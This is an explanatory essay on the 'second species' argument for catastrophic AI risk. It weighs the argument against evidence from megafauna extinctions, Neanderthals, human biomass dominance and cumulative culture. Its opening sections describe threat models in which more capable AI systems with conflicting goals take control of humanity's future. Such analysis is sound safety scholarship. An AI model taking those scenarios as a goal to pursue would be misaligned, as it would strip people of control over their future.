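# The Human Precedent: Inferring Catastrophic AI Risk from Human Intelligence and Past Technologies

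## What is the argument from human intelligence?

The argument from human intelligence holds that if engineers build artificial intelligence (AI) with greater cognitive abilities than humans have, the fate of humans could come to depend on the AI. Proponents cite as evidence the *human precedent*, the fact that one species with unusual cognitive abilities came to control much of the planet. Gorillas, for example, are far stronger than people, yet their survival now depends mostly on what people do. Proponents attribute this to human cognitive abilities.

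Unlike most other arguments for worrying about AI, the human precedent doesn't include an account of how the harm would happen, such as a terrorist using AI to design a weapon. This makes it quick to state but hard to check. Even writers who take it seriously disagree about how much it shows.

The harm in question is an *existential catastrophe*, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. A rough parallel is a twenty-year-old who dies in an accident and another who spends a long life in a coma. Both lose nearly everything they might have done. *Disempowerment* is a lasting loss of human control over the future, with or without extinction. It resembles the position of an old man whose relatives have permanently taken over his house, bank account and medical decisions. He may eat well and feel no pain, but he no longer decides anything that matters. Carlsmith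 (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, uses one premise to say that AI systems will permanently disempower nearly all of humanity and a separate premise to say that this would be an existential catastrophe.

Writers differ on how capable the AI would have to be. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds humans across most cognitive tasks. A pocket calculator is better than people at long division but can do little else, whereas an AGI could do work as different as accounting and laboratory research. *Superintelligence* is AI far more capable than any human across nearly all cognitive tasks. A chess grandmaster has a similar lead over a beginner, but only at chess. In *Letter from Utopia*, an interview with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, Fitch quotes Bostrom's working definition: an intellect that "greatly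 exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" across almost every field.

As of late 2026, the abilities AI models need for doing AI research are rising fast and getting harder to measure, according to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the best models went in six months from struggling with a difficult strategy video game to winning over 90% of runs at base difficulty. However, they also report that six models tested on eleven realistic tasks from the research group Epoch AI could not yet automate the group's work.

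### The argument in five steps

1. Humans control the planet to a degree that no other species has matched.
2. Human cognitive abilities explain that control.
3. AI will come to exceed humans in those abilities.
4. So AI could take the controlling position that humans now hold.
5. So humans face a risk of disempowerment or extinction, even if nobody can name the route by which it would happen.

Carlsmith illustrates human control with the city of Tokyo, the Large Hadron Collider and the Bingham Canyon Mine. No other animal has made anything of that scale and sophistication on purpose. AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* (2024), a wiki page from a group that studies the future of AI, points out that when humans and other animals want the same land, the humans usually get it.

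Carlsmith's list of "cognitive abilities" includes planning, learning, communicating, remembering, experimenting and cooperating, and Carlsmith adds that people use these abilities within a culture and technology that they inherit. The explanation is therefore broader than a claim about individual cleverness, and it matters a great deal how much inherited culture and technology contribute.

The case that AI could exceed these abilities starts from the physical limits of the brain. A brain has to fit inside a skull, it runs on about 20 watts, and its neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second. Carlsmith, drawing on Bostrom, compares this with computers that can fill warehouses and have clocks that tick two billion times a second, roughly ten million times as fast. Speed does not guarantee good judgement, but it would be odd if a brain with these constraints were the upper limit of what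 a thinking system can do.

Some people deny that AI can become smarter than humans, or that the idea makes sense. Russell (2019), a computer scientist at Berkeley, answers two of them in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*. A report from AI100, a study of AI's long-term prospects, describes a race of superhuman robots as probably not even possible. Russell objects that the report gives no evidence for this. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, argued that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase because intelligence has many dimensions. Russell replies that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, so by Kelly's reasoning humans are not smarter than chimpanzees, yet this has not protected chimpanzees from humans. Carlsmith similarly points out that houses differ in many ways, but a mansion can still be better to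 live in than a shack.

Step 5 contains the unusual claim that the risk does not depend on a known route to catastrophe. Russell compares telling people to "just switch off" a superintelligent machine to telling them to beat AlphaGo, the program that became world champion at the board game Go, by putting stones on the right squares. Similarly, a beginner playing a champion can be confident of losing without being able to predict a single move.

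But the beginner also knows that the champion is trying to win, and nothing in the human precedent establishes that an AI would be. The history of humans and gorillas may show that greater ability brings a controlling position, but it doesn't show what an AI would want to do with that position. Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, fills this gap with premises about goals. Ngo argues that, without a concerted effort to prevent it, there is a significant chance that people will build AIs much more intelligent than humans, that these AIs will be autonomous agents with large-scale goals, that their goals will conflict with human ones, and that they will gain control of humanity's future. The second and third premises have no counterpart in the five steps.

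Carlsmith's 2021 report also treats the comparison between humans and other animals as background, not as the basis of its case. It uses a separate six-premise argument about incentives and power-seeking to estimate about a 5% chance of existential catastrophe by 2070. Carlsmith raised that estimate to more than 10% in May 2022.

### A strong version and a weak one

*Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (Ngo, 2019) lists six arguments for prioritizing AI safety, roughly from the most specific to the most general. The last, the "argument from large impacts", has two versions.

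On the strong version, AGI will make humans the second most intelligent species on the planet. Since intelligence allowed humans to control the world, much more intelligent entities should end up controlling the human future "unless there are reliable and feasible ways to prevent it", and Ngo added that nobody had yet discovered any. This is now called the *second species argument*, and the five steps above set it out. Its wording varies in strength. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (2024) ends its summary with the unqualified conclusion that AI will dominate humans. Concluding that AI "could" dominate humans is safer, because a single precedent can show that something is possible far more easily than that it must happen again.

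The weak version leaves out the comparison with other animals. It starts from the claim that AGI will change the economy at least as much as the industrial revolution did, and will therefore alter the long-term course of history. AI Impacts gives this *large impacts argument* in two steps: AI will have very large impacts relative to the scale of human society, and large impacts generally raise the chance of large risks.

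The conclusion drawn from the weak version has changed over time. In 2019, Ngo used it to argue that studying how to direct AI's impact could be very valuable. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from large impacts* (2021) similarly concludes that AI is especially likely to be worth trying to influence. Both conclusions depend on people being able to influence AI's impact, a condition Ngo credits to the researcher Ben Garfinkel, who noted that it may not have held for the industrial revolution. The 2024 summary instead concludes that AI is dangerous. Expecting AI to matter as much as steam power is a reason to pay attention to it, but concluding that it is dangerous also requires the claim that big changes tend to bring big harms. Critics dispute that claim, pointing out, for example, that electricity also has enormous effects and nobody classes power companies as an existential risk.

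Finding both versions plausible does not provide two separate confirmations, because the strong conclusion implies a version of the weak one. If AI took control from humans, that would be a very large impact. AI Impacts cautions that the arguments on its list often do not use independent evidence. Ngo had a related worry that when a field's conclusions stay the same while the reasons for them change, the cause may be motivated thinking.

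The versions also differ in the past cases they rely on. Forecasters have standard terms for reasoning from past cases. Suppose a couple want to know whether their new kitchen will be ready on time. Their builder has a detailed plan and promises six weeks, but seven of ten neighbours who had similar work done say it ran late. The ten kitchens are a *reference class*, a set of past cases similar enough to the new one to predict it. The *base rate* is how often the outcome occurred within that class, which here is 70%. If the couple forecast from the base rate and set the builder's plan aside, they are taking the *outside view*. Their *prior* is the probability they give to a delay before they count some further piece of evidence. Here the prior is 70%, before they learn that this builder finished the last five kitchens on schedule.

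The obvious reference class for the second species argument contains one case, the rise of humans. The large impacts argument draws on only a handful of cases, such as agriculture, industry and nuclear weapons, and none of them was a new kind of agent with abilities beyond those of its makers.

### Where the argument comes from

The comparison predates the computer. In June 1863, less than four years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter by Samuel Butler under the pseudonym Cellarius. Butler, who later wrote the novel *Erewhon*, asked what creature would follow humans "in the supremacy of the earth" and answered that "we are ourselves creating our own successors". He wrote that the self-regulating power engineers were giving to machines would be to them "what intellect has been to the human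 race".

Butler predicted that machines would domesticate humans. People would become to the machines "what the horse and the dog are to man", and would probably be better off for it, since the machines would need people to feed them, repair them and help them reproduce. The letter then ends by demanding "war to the death" against every machine. Its tone is playfully ironic throughout, so it is hard to tell whether Butler was serious about the prediction or the call for war.

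Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, discussed this theme in two BBC radio broadcasts in 1951. *Irony with a Point* (Gonçalves, 2023) examines both. On 15 May, Turing likened the danger from thinking machines to the possibility that humans "might be superseded by the pig or the rat". He said people had stopped worrying about pigs and rats because those animals had lived alongside them for so long without becoming much cleverer. He considered the danger from machines closer, and thought that if it came at all, it would almost certainly come within the next thousand years. In the other broadcast, he went further and cited *Erewhon*: "At some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control." Historians disagree about how to interpret such remarks. Gonçalves reads them as satire of intellectuals who feared for their status, but also thinks Turing sincerely believed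 that such machines were possible.

Bostrom (2014) argued in *Superintelligence* that humans owe their "dominant position" to having cleverer brains than other animals. Just as the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, the fate of humans would come to depend on a machine superintelligence. He named one human advantage, that "we get to make the first move". *The Economist*, in a review that Russell quotes, described the prospect as "introducing a second intelligent species onto Earth".

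In the 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Russell named the comparison the *gorilla problem*, the question of whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world that includes machines with substantially greater intelligence. In a passage that Transpolitica's *The Control Problem* reprints, Russell writes that the ancestors of modern gorillas accidentally produced the lineage that led to humans about ten million years ago, and that gorillas now have "essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow". Ngo supplied the other common label in a 2020 report, warning that humanity might become "only Earth's second most powerful 'species'". Ngo conceded that human evolution and AI development are not fully analogous, but used the comparison because humans are the best available example of general intelligence.

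In 2021, Carlsmith called the argument "suggestive, but far from airtight". The version in *Gentleness and the artificial Other* (Carlsmith, 2024) has a single premise, that AGIs would be like a second advanced species on Earth, more powerful than humans. The conclusion is "That's scary." Carlsmith calls this "very far from airtight logic" but likes it as an intuition pump, a thought that prompts a judgement without proving it. Carlsmith also complains that the comparison presents a new kind of mind chiefly as a rival and leaves out the wonder and fellow-feeling that meeting another species can involve.

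### Which steps are in dispute

Few people dispute that humans control the planet to an unusual degree (step 1), though Carlsmith notes that human power over other species has limits.

The claim that cognitive abilities explain this control (step 2) is much less certain. Chimpanzees are far more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to them. AI Impacts also suggests that humans may owe their position more to stored and shared knowledge than to individual minds.

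AI already exceeds people at particular tasks, but step 3 leaves unresolved whether it will exceed them in the abilities that confer power. Superhuman skill at a task does not always confer power, since calculators have been superhuman at arithmetic for decades.

Whether AI would then take the controlling position (step 4) depends on how well the comparison between humans and other animals applies to AI. Chimpanzees did not steer human evolution, whereas people choose how to build AI and what to let it do.

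The precedent offers least support for step 5, the inference from a controlling position to catastrophe. Butler's horses and dogs live under human control, and many of them live well. AI Impacts observes that powerful countries have colonised weaker ones without wiping them out, and that most colonies eventually gained independence. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, writing in the journal *Philosophy of AI*, analyse the case for existential risk as two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. The history of humans and other animals bears mainly on how a species becomes powerful. A person could accept everything the gorilla example shows about that and still reject the second premise, which depends on the AI systems' goals.

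## What did human dominance do to other species?

Gorillas are one of many species whose fate came to depend on people. Since *Homo sapiens* spread out of Africa, people have hunted some species to extinction, bred others by the billion and left many more roughly as they were. The second species argument is based on this record. The losses are heaviest among large animals, and researchers still disagree about how much people are to blame.

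### The loss of the large mammals

Over the past 120,000 years, the Earth has lost about half of its mammal species weighing 45 kg or more, as Lemoine and colleagues report in *Megafauna extinctions in the late-Quaternary are linked to human range expansion* (2023). Biologists call such large animals *megafauna*, though their weight cut-offs vary. The group ranges from animals about the size of a big sheep to mammoths.

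The biggest animals fared worst. *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions* (Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues, 2024) counts 57 species of plant-eating land mammals that weighed at least a tonne. Only 11 survived to the year 1000, including three elephants, four rhinoceroses and the common hippopotamus. Those that died out included mammoths, giant ground sloths and a giant marsupial. By contrast, very few mammals weighing between 1 and 9 kg died out.

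Some continents lost far more than others. The table uses figures from Our World in Data's *Did humans cause the Quaternary megafauna extinction?* (2022), which count genera. A genus is a group of closely related species, such as *Panthera*, which includes lions, tigers and leopards. A genus counts as lost if it disappeared from the continent, even if it survived elsewhere.

| Continent | Genera of large mammals lost | Main period of loss (years ago) | Arrival of modern humans (years ago) |
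|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 10 of 48 (21%) | At least three in the last 11,700 | Evolved there |
| Eurasia | 9 of 26 (35%) | 48,000–23,000 and 14,000–10,000 | 48,000–40,000 in Europe |
| North America | 34 of 47 (72%) | 13,500–11,500 | 20,000–12,000 |
| South America | 50 of 60 (83%) | 12,000–8,000 | 16,000–8,000 |
| Australia | 14 of 16 (88%) | Possibly 50,000–40,000 | 65,000–44,000 |

The arrival dates are rough, and in the Americas the ranges are too wide to settle the order of events on their own. Islands give a clearer sequence. Ground sloths died out on the American mainland around 11,000 years ago but survived on Caribbean islands until about 4,500 years ago, and their disappearance matches the arrival of people more closely than changes in climate. The end of the ice age does not easily explain the sloths' extinction, since the island ones outlasted it by six thousand years.

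### Hunting or climate?

The last ice age peaked and ended while people were spreading around the world, so the two possible causes of the extinctions, climate change and humans, overlap in time. Supporters of a climatic explanation argue that large animals lost their habitat as grassland turned into forest or long droughts dried out whole regions. Some individual cases support this explanation well. For example, Zazula and colleagues, cited by Our World in Data, found that mastodons, relatives of the elephant, had vanished from the Arctic and Subarctic before people settled there.

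The main objection to climate as the cause of the large-mammal extinctions is that these animals had survived many earlier ice ages. Svenning and colleagues point out that elephants and their relatives lived continuously in Europe for about 18 million years and in North America for about 16 million, then disappeared from both within the last 10,000 years or so. Several earlier ice ages were at least as severe as the last one. They killed off other organisms, such as trees in Europe and molluscs in the Atlantic, but did not affect large animals disproportionately.

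Statistical comparisons across regions also suggest that people, more than climate, caused the extinctions. In *Global late Quaternary megafauna extinctions linked to humans, not climate change*, Sandom and colleagues found that the history of human presence accounts for 64% of the variation in how many large mammal species a region lost. Their best model using only climate accounts for 20%. Losses were lowest in sub-Saharan Africa, where large animals had lived alongside humans and their ancestors for longest, and highest where *Homo sapiens* was the first human species to arrive. One proposed reason is that African animals had time to adapt to human hunters, though nobody knows exactly what that adaptation involved.

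Bergman, Pedersen and colleagues (2023), in *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna*, used the genomes of 139 living species of large mammals to estimate how large their breeding populations were at different times in the past. An animal inherits one copy of its genome from each parent. In a small population the parents tend to share recent ancestors, so the two copies are more alike. Researchers can therefore estimate past population sizes by comparing the copies at many points.

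The team then tested whether climate could predict those population sizes. They fitted models to the period from 742,000 to 100,000 years ago and used them to predict the last 100,000 years. The predictions held up until about 75,000 years ago and then became steadily worse. Overall, populations shrank by about 3% between one million and 50,000 years ago, and have shrunk by about 89% since then. The most accurate of the 32 models they compared used only the timing of human arrival.

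The evidence is strong that populations fell after people arrived, but it does not separate the effects of hunting from those of fire, or of anything else that began at about the same time. The three statistical studies are also less independent than they look, because Jens-Christian Svenning is an author of all of them and of the 2024 review. The essay *Destructive by nature?* contrasts Lemoine's result with a similarly elaborate analysis by Stewart and colleagues, who attribute the declines to climate.

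Archaeologists have looked for direct traces of hunting, and in July 2026 two teams drew very different conclusions. Ben Potter, James Chatters and colleagues studied animal bones from 50 early sites between Alaska and South America. They estimate that the largest plant-eaters, such as mammoths and giant ground sloths, supplied 83% to 88% of the food, according to the University of Alaska Fairbanks' *First Americans hunted largest game through Western Hemisphere*. Rabbits were far more common than mammoths but barely appear at the campsites, which suggests that people sought out the big animals.

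Metin Eren and colleagues examined the 15 well-documented North American sites where stone points of the Clovis culture, about 13,000 years old, lie with the remains of mammoths and their relatives. According to Popular Archaeology's *Were Clovis foragers in Late Pleistocene North America big-game hunters*, they argue that nobody can yet tell from such a site whether people killed the animal or found it dead. Their argument weakens the evidence that hunting drove these animals extinct, but it does not add evidence that climate did.

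The evidence is even thinner in Australia, where archaeologists have found no kill sites. A leg bone from an extinct kangaroo has a cut that earlier researchers attributed to butchery. *Australia's First Peoples* concludes that someone probably made the cut after the bone had dried out or fossilised, perhaps while collecting fossils.

Researchers remain split on what caused the extinctions. *The state of the late Quaternary megafauna extinction debate* (2025), a systematic review of 360 papers, found that researchers attributed the extinctions mainly to people in 23% of papers, to climate in 23% and to a mixture in 20%, while about a third of papers gave no main cause. In ecology journals, 36% of papers attributed them mainly to people and 17% to climate. In journals of Quaternary science, the study of the last 2.6 million years, 31% attributed them mainly to climate and 15% to people. These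 counts are a poor guide to which side is right because they give a study of one Siberian valley the same weight as a study of the whole world. The global studies overwhelmingly identified people as the main cause, as did almost all the studies of islands.

People are therefore the most likely main cause of the extinctions worldwide, though how much climate contributed on the continents is still unsettled. The second species argument requires that people caused the extinctions, whether by hunting or by other means, so a species that was already dying out when people arrived is weak evidence of human power.

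A small human population could cause these extinctions gradually. The world had only about 5 million people by 8000 BCE, when most of the losses were over. Sites in South America where people killed large animals span about 10,000 years, so many of the species there declined over hundreds of human generations. Mammoths and ground sloths bred slowly, so a few extra deaths each year could eventually wipe out a population.

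### How much of the planet do humans control now?

Ecologists often compare animals by *biomass*, the total weight of all the animals of a given kind. By this measure, people make up 36% of the world's mammals, livestock and pets 59%, and wild mammals 5%, according to Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world’s mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025). The world's dogs weigh about as much as all its wild land mammals. The wild share is the least certain number, because researchers have global population reports for only about 6% of land mammal species. Plausible corrections still leave it far below 10%. Poultry also outweighs wild birds, although wild birds make up 14% to 44% of the total, depending on the method.

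This imbalance is recent. Lior Greenspoon and colleagues estimate in *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (2025) that wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes in the 1850s, roughly as much as people and their domesticated mammals combined. People and domesticated mammals now weigh about 1,100 million tonnes. Wild mammals have fallen to about 60 million tonnes, according to the Weizmann Institute of Science, where Greenspoon works.

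People increased the total weight of land mammals as well as replacing wild ones. Land mammals weighed perhaps 120 million tonnes 100,000 years ago, and their total weight has since grown about ninefold because of fossil fuels, fertiliser and more productive crops. The ancient figure is uncertain, and *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* criticises journalists and campaigners for ignoring this. Even if the true figure were twice as high, today's total would still be more than four times as large.

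Livestock production occupies over a quarter of the Earth's land surface, according to *Livestock–wildlife interactions*. The total land people use is larger, since it also includes cities, roads and fields that grow food for people.

Extinction rates are harder to estimate. Biologists compare them with the *background rate*, the rate at which species would die out without people. Suppose the background rate is one species in a million each year. A group of 10,000 species would then lose one species per century. At a thousand times that rate, it would lose ten every year. Mongabay's *A slowdown, not salvation* (2025) notes that some estimates of the current rate are as high as a thousand times the background rate. But it also describes a new study in which Kristen Saban and John Wiens examined 912 documented extinctions over the past 500 years and found that the rate appears to have peaked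 about a century ago.

Those 912 extinctions are under 0.05% of nearly two million species. The true number is higher, because species can vanish before anyone has described them. Saban and Wiens also caution against extending past rates into the future in either direction. According to the University of Arizona's *Extinction rates have slowed across many plant and animal groups, study shows*, most of the extinctions behind the alarming forecasts happened on islands, where people had introduced species such as rats and cats, whereas the main threat today is habitat destruction. Large mammals remain at risk despite the slowdown, with about 47% of living species weighing 10 kg or more officially vulnerable or endangered.

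Counting only extinctions can also hide most of the harm. About 2% of marine mammal species have gone extinct since the 1850s, but the total weight of marine mammals has fallen by about 70%.

### What happened to the other human species?

*Homo sapiens* once shared the planet with several other kinds of human, the closest historical case of rivals with similar abilities. Neanderthals lived in Europe and western Asia for hundreds of thousands of years. They made stone tools, used fire and hunted animals as large as straight-tusked elephants. They disappeared about 40,000 years ago, within several thousand years of *Homo sapiens* becoming established in Europe.

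Neanderthals could kill elephants, but they seem to have changed their surroundings much less than later people did. *On the ecological impact of prehistoric hunter-gatherers in Europe* uses simulations to estimate how much hunting would explain the vegetation of two periods. In a warm period before the last ice age, when only Neanderthals lived in Europe, hunting would have had to reduce the amount of plants that large animals ate by 20–25%, if people did not burn the land. Under the same assumption, the *Homo sapiens* hunters who lived there after the ice age would have had to reduce it by 80–90%.

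Researchers offer several explanations for why Neanderthals disappeared. *Homo sapiens* may have outcompeted them for food and territory, perhaps helped by larger social networks, though there is very little direct evidence of large-scale killing. Neanderthals also lived in small, scattered, inbred groups, which would have left them vulnerable to a run of bad winters or a few years with few births. The climate swung sharply during their last millennia, and new diseases may have reached them. These explanations are compatible, since even a slight disadvantage can wipe out a small population under stress.

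The timing also complicates a simple story of conquest. *Homo sapiens* lived in the Levant, at the eastern end of the Mediterranean, around 100,000 years ago, and Neanderthals lived there tens of thousands of years later. The two species evidently met or nearly met more than once without *Homo sapiens* permanently replacing the Neanderthals.

Neanderthals interbred with *Homo sapiens*, and most people with ancestry from outside Africa have around 2% Neanderthal DNA. Some people in Oceania also get a few percent of their DNA from the Denisovans, another extinct human group known mainly from Asia. Some researchers think interbreeding was part of the reason Neanderthals disappeared, because a large population can absorb a small one over many generations. Neanderthals support the human precedent less clearly than mammoths do, because *Homo sapiens* may have become the only surviving human species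 through numbers or luck as much as through greater intelligence.

### The range of fates

Extinction is only one of the things that happened to other species. The table gives an example of each main outcome.

| Fate | Example | Scale | Did people intend it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driven extinct | Moas, the giant flightless birds of New Zealand | All nine species, about 600 years ago | They meant to kill birds for food, but probably not to end the species |
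| Reduced | Whales and other marine mammals | Total weight down about 70% since the 1850s | They meant to kill individual animals, but not to empty the sea |
| Domesticated | Aurochs, the wild ancestor of cattle | Cattle are now 38% of mammal biomass | They meant to breed cattle, but the loss of the wild form was a by-product |
| Protected | European bison | Numbers up more than 16,000% since the 1960s | They meant to save it, after nearly wiping it out |
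| Thriving alongside humans | Deer and wild boar | Almost half the biomass of wild land mammals | Mostly not |
| Barely affected | Most genera of plants and animals | Under 0.5% of more than 22,000 genera lost in 500 years | Any harm was mostly a by-product |

The figure for deer and boar comes from Our World in Data, and the figure for genera comes from *Species are vanishing at an unprecedented rate*. The last row is the loosest measure, because a genus can survive while most of its members disappear.

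Most of the harm was a by-product of people pursuing other goals. People in Central Africa ate about 1.1 million tonnes of wild meat in 2022, according to *Increase in wild animal consumption across Central Africa*. That is more than half the estimated weight of all the mammals in the region's forests in 2000. The hunters want food or income, and an empty forest would provide neither. Animals that people introduced to islands also did enormous damage that hardly anyone wanted. Some of the harm was deliberate, however. From 1888 to 1909, the Tasmanian government paid bounties on more than 2,000 thylacines, striped marsupial predators that farmers blamed for killing sheep, and the species later died out.

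The species that did well also depended on human choices. Svenning and colleagues attribute the recovery of Europe's large animals to people's greater tolerance of them. The number of grey wolves has risen more than 1,800% since the 1960s, but Europeans are now debating whether to cull them. Cattle have a greater total weight than any other large mammal, but farmers decide when nearly all of them breed and die.

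Human control has limits. People have spent centuries trying to get rid of rats and mosquitoes, with little success outside a few islands and treated areas. In general, small animals that breed quickly have coped far better with people than large animals that breed slowly. Any probability drawn from this history therefore depends heavily on which animals are counted. Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* gives figures from 0 to 67% for the share of species that die out because a far more intelligent one appears.

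### How long did it take?

*Homo sapiens* appeared about 300,000 years ago, according to *Environmental changes and the emergence of zoonoses*. Bergman and colleagues estimate that the steep decline in large mammals began about 50,000 years ago worldwide, with regional dates ranging from 76,000 to 32,000 years ago. So for roughly the first five-sixths of its existence, the species had no comparable effect on other large animals, although its brain was already about as big as it is today.

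Some researchers think human influence began much earlier. Africa lost several kinds of large predators and plant-eaters well before *Homo sapiens* existed, and earlier human species may have been partly responsible, though climate is a rival explanation there too. Those losses happened over millions of years and affected far fewer regions.

The growth since then has been very uneven. If the 300,000 years of *Homo sapiens* were a single day, the steep decline of large mammals would begin at about 8 p.m. and farming shortly after 11 p.m. People and their livestock would begin to outweigh the world's wild mammals only in the last minute.

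## Was it intelligence that gave humans their power?

*Homo sapiens* had a large brain long before it had much effect on other large animals, so a large brain was not enough to give people control of the planet. This is a problem for the second species argument, which depends on the claim that human cognitive abilities explain that control (step 2). Some anthropologists think people gained control less because of how clever each person is than because of how much they learn from one another.

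### How culture builds what nobody could invent

*Cumulative culture* is knowledge and tools that build up over generations because people learn from one another. A family recipe is a small example. A grandmother makes a plain stew, her son adds wine, and his daughter finds that it tastes better the next day. None of them had to come up with the final dish alone.

In *The cultural niche*, Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) argue that people were able to live in almost every habitat on land because of cumulative culture. They accept that the average person is probably better than the average chimpanzee at planning and at reasoning about causes. But they think nobody is clever enough to work out alone how to survive in a place like the Arctic.

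Their main example is the Central Inuit of Arctic Canada, who lived through winters that averaged −25 to −35 °C. They made parkas from caribou skins taken in autumn, when the fur was the right thickness, and sewed them with bone needles that left holes narrower than the thread. They heated snow houses with soapstone lamps that burned seal fat. They had only driftwood, horn and antler for making bows, so they lashed sinew to the backs to keep the bows from breaking. A newcomer would have needed nearly all of this knowledge at once, because someone with good boots but no food would still starve.

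The main rival view comes from the psychologists Leda Cosmides and Steven Pinker, the anthropologist John Tooby and others. They hold that people succeed because they can reason about cause and effect and improvise solutions to new problems. Those solutions then spread with little effort because people learn from one another.

Boyd and colleagues reply that saving effort cannot be the only benefit of copying. When few people copy, they mostly copy someone who has worked out the answer for themselves, so they get good information with little effort and copying spreads. As copying becomes common, people increasingly copy other copiers, and the information is more likely to be out of date. Copying stops spreading when the harm from outdated information cancels out the benefit of the effort saved. At that point, the population is no better adapted than one in which nobody copies.

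Copying helps the whole population only if it also improves what people know. One way is through small changes, since a small random change to a decent bow has almost an even chance of improving it, whereas a large one will usually ruin it. An animal that cannot copy has to start again each generation, but a boy who copies his uncle's bow starts with all its improvements. He can then borrow a better way of plaiting the sinew from a hunter in the next village, and may end up with the best bow anyone has made without anyone inventing anything new.

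People can benefit from a practice without understanding why it works. Bitter manioc, a root crop, contains cyanide, and *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* describes how people remove it by lengthy soaking and toasting. Amounts too small to taste can still do serious harm over the years, so a cook who reasonably skipped a step because the food tasted fine would slowly poison the family.

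The review *Through Time and Across Traits* lists the cultural account of how humans became unusual alongside other explanations, including the idea that life in groups rewarded skill at forming alliances and deceiving rivals.

### Stranded explorers and lost tools

Explorers who ran out of supplies provide a rough test of what intelligence can do without local knowledge. Sir John Franklin set out in 1845 to find a sea route north of Canada, with two ships and three years of food. Ice trapped the ships at King William Island, and everyone died of starvation and scurvy, perhaps made worse by lead from their tinned food. The Netsilik, a Central Inuit people, had lived there for almost a thousand years, and their name for the main harbour, which means "lots of fat", suggests that food was plentiful for people who knew how to get it.

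Starting in 1903, Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island. He learned from the Netsilik how to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage dog sleds, and his crew survived. Henrich and McElreath's *The Evolution of Cultural Evolution* describes a case similar to Franklin's. Robert Burke set out across Australia in 1860 with three companions and twelve weeks of food. On the way back they began eating their pack animals, and one man died of illness and exhaustion. Henrich (2009) remarks that a local adolescent could easily have survived in the sort of places where such explorers died.

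These stories are good evidence that intelligence without local knowledge often fails, though they are not controlled experiments. Franklin had two ships' crews to feed, while Inuit groups were small, and writers tend to choose the expeditions that went wrong. The stories also don't show that local knowledge is enough without intelligence, since a chimpanzee that spent the same two winters with the Netsilik would have learned almost nothing that Amundsen learned.

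If skills depend on culture, a group should also be able to lose them without becoming less intelligent. This happened to the Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland. In the 1820s, an epidemic apparently killed the older people who knew how to make kayaks, bows and fishing spears. The survivors remembered these tools but could not make them, and their population shrank. Around 1862, Inuit from Baffin Island arrived and reintroduced the tools. The Polar Inuit adopted them immediately, and their numbers grew.

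Tasmania is a more famous case but a weaker one. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, argues that Tasmanians lost a series of valuable skills over about 8,000 years, probably including bone tools, cold-weather clothing, nets and boomerangs, because the island had too few people. Pupils usually end up slightly worse than the best teacher, so a skill declines unless someone occasionally surpasses that teacher, which happens less often in a small population.

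Critics dispute both the losses and the explanation. A review cited in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* points out that Tasmanians lost simple bone tools but made more complex things, including clothes and canoes. Krist Vaesen, Mark Collard and colleagues found no archaeological support for the idea that population size drives innovation, according to Leiden University's *Population size fails to explain the evolution of complex culture* (2016). However, Collard had earlier worked with Ruttle and others on *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (2013), which found that larger populations had richer and more complex toolkits among 40 farming and herding groups.

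An experiment with paper planes also produced evidence against Henrich's view. Participants in each new "generation" saw planes made by one, two or four earlier participants. Among these groups, flight distances improved only for those who saw one person's planes, and by about as much as for people who worked alone. But one person can design a good paper plane in an afternoon, so the task may be too easy to need culture. The dispute is mainly about whether larger populations accumulate more knowledge, and people could still depend on inherited knowledge even if population size did not matter.

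### What toddlers can do that apes cannot

*Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) compared 105 two-year-old children with 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans on 16 tasks. Some tasks were about the physical world, such as following a hidden object or judging which of two quantities was larger, and others were social, such as copying a solution or working out what someone intended. In one social task, the children copied an adult to get a reward out of a tube, while the apes bit the tube and tried to break it.

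According to *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, the children and chimpanzees did about equally well on the physical tasks, but the children did much better than both kinds of ape on the social ones. Herrmann's team concluded that the results did not support the idea that humans simply have more general intelligence.

That conclusion is easy to overstate. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, and human ten-year-olds would have beaten them easily on the physical tasks too. The demonstrators were also human, which gave the children the advantage of watching their own species. The results fit the idea that children become good at learning from people early in life and then use that ability to learn other skills.

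Dean and colleagues tested whether groups could build up a solution in steps. They gave preschool children, chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys a puzzle box that released better rewards for longer sequences of actions. *Human Teaching and Cumulative Cultural Evolution* reports that the longer solutions spread only among the children, and that only the children did much teaching, imitating and sharing. *Young children fail to generate an additive ratchet effect* objects that nobody tested how far a child could get alone, so the groups may not have achieved anything that a single child couldn't.

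Chimpanzees do have traditions, such as cracking nuts with stones, and some researchers think a few of these built up gradually. But chimpanzees are reluctant to change their methods. *Foundations of cumulative culture in apes* describes an experiment in which most chimpanzees that knew a slow way of getting food kept using it after seeing a faster one. Most switched only when researchers made the old way much slower.

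After watching an adult open a puzzle box, children repeat every step, including the pointless ones, while chimpanzees mostly skip those. Copying every step is inefficient with a puzzle box, but it would help children learn to prepare manioc, which can be poisonous if they skip a step whose purpose they don't understand.

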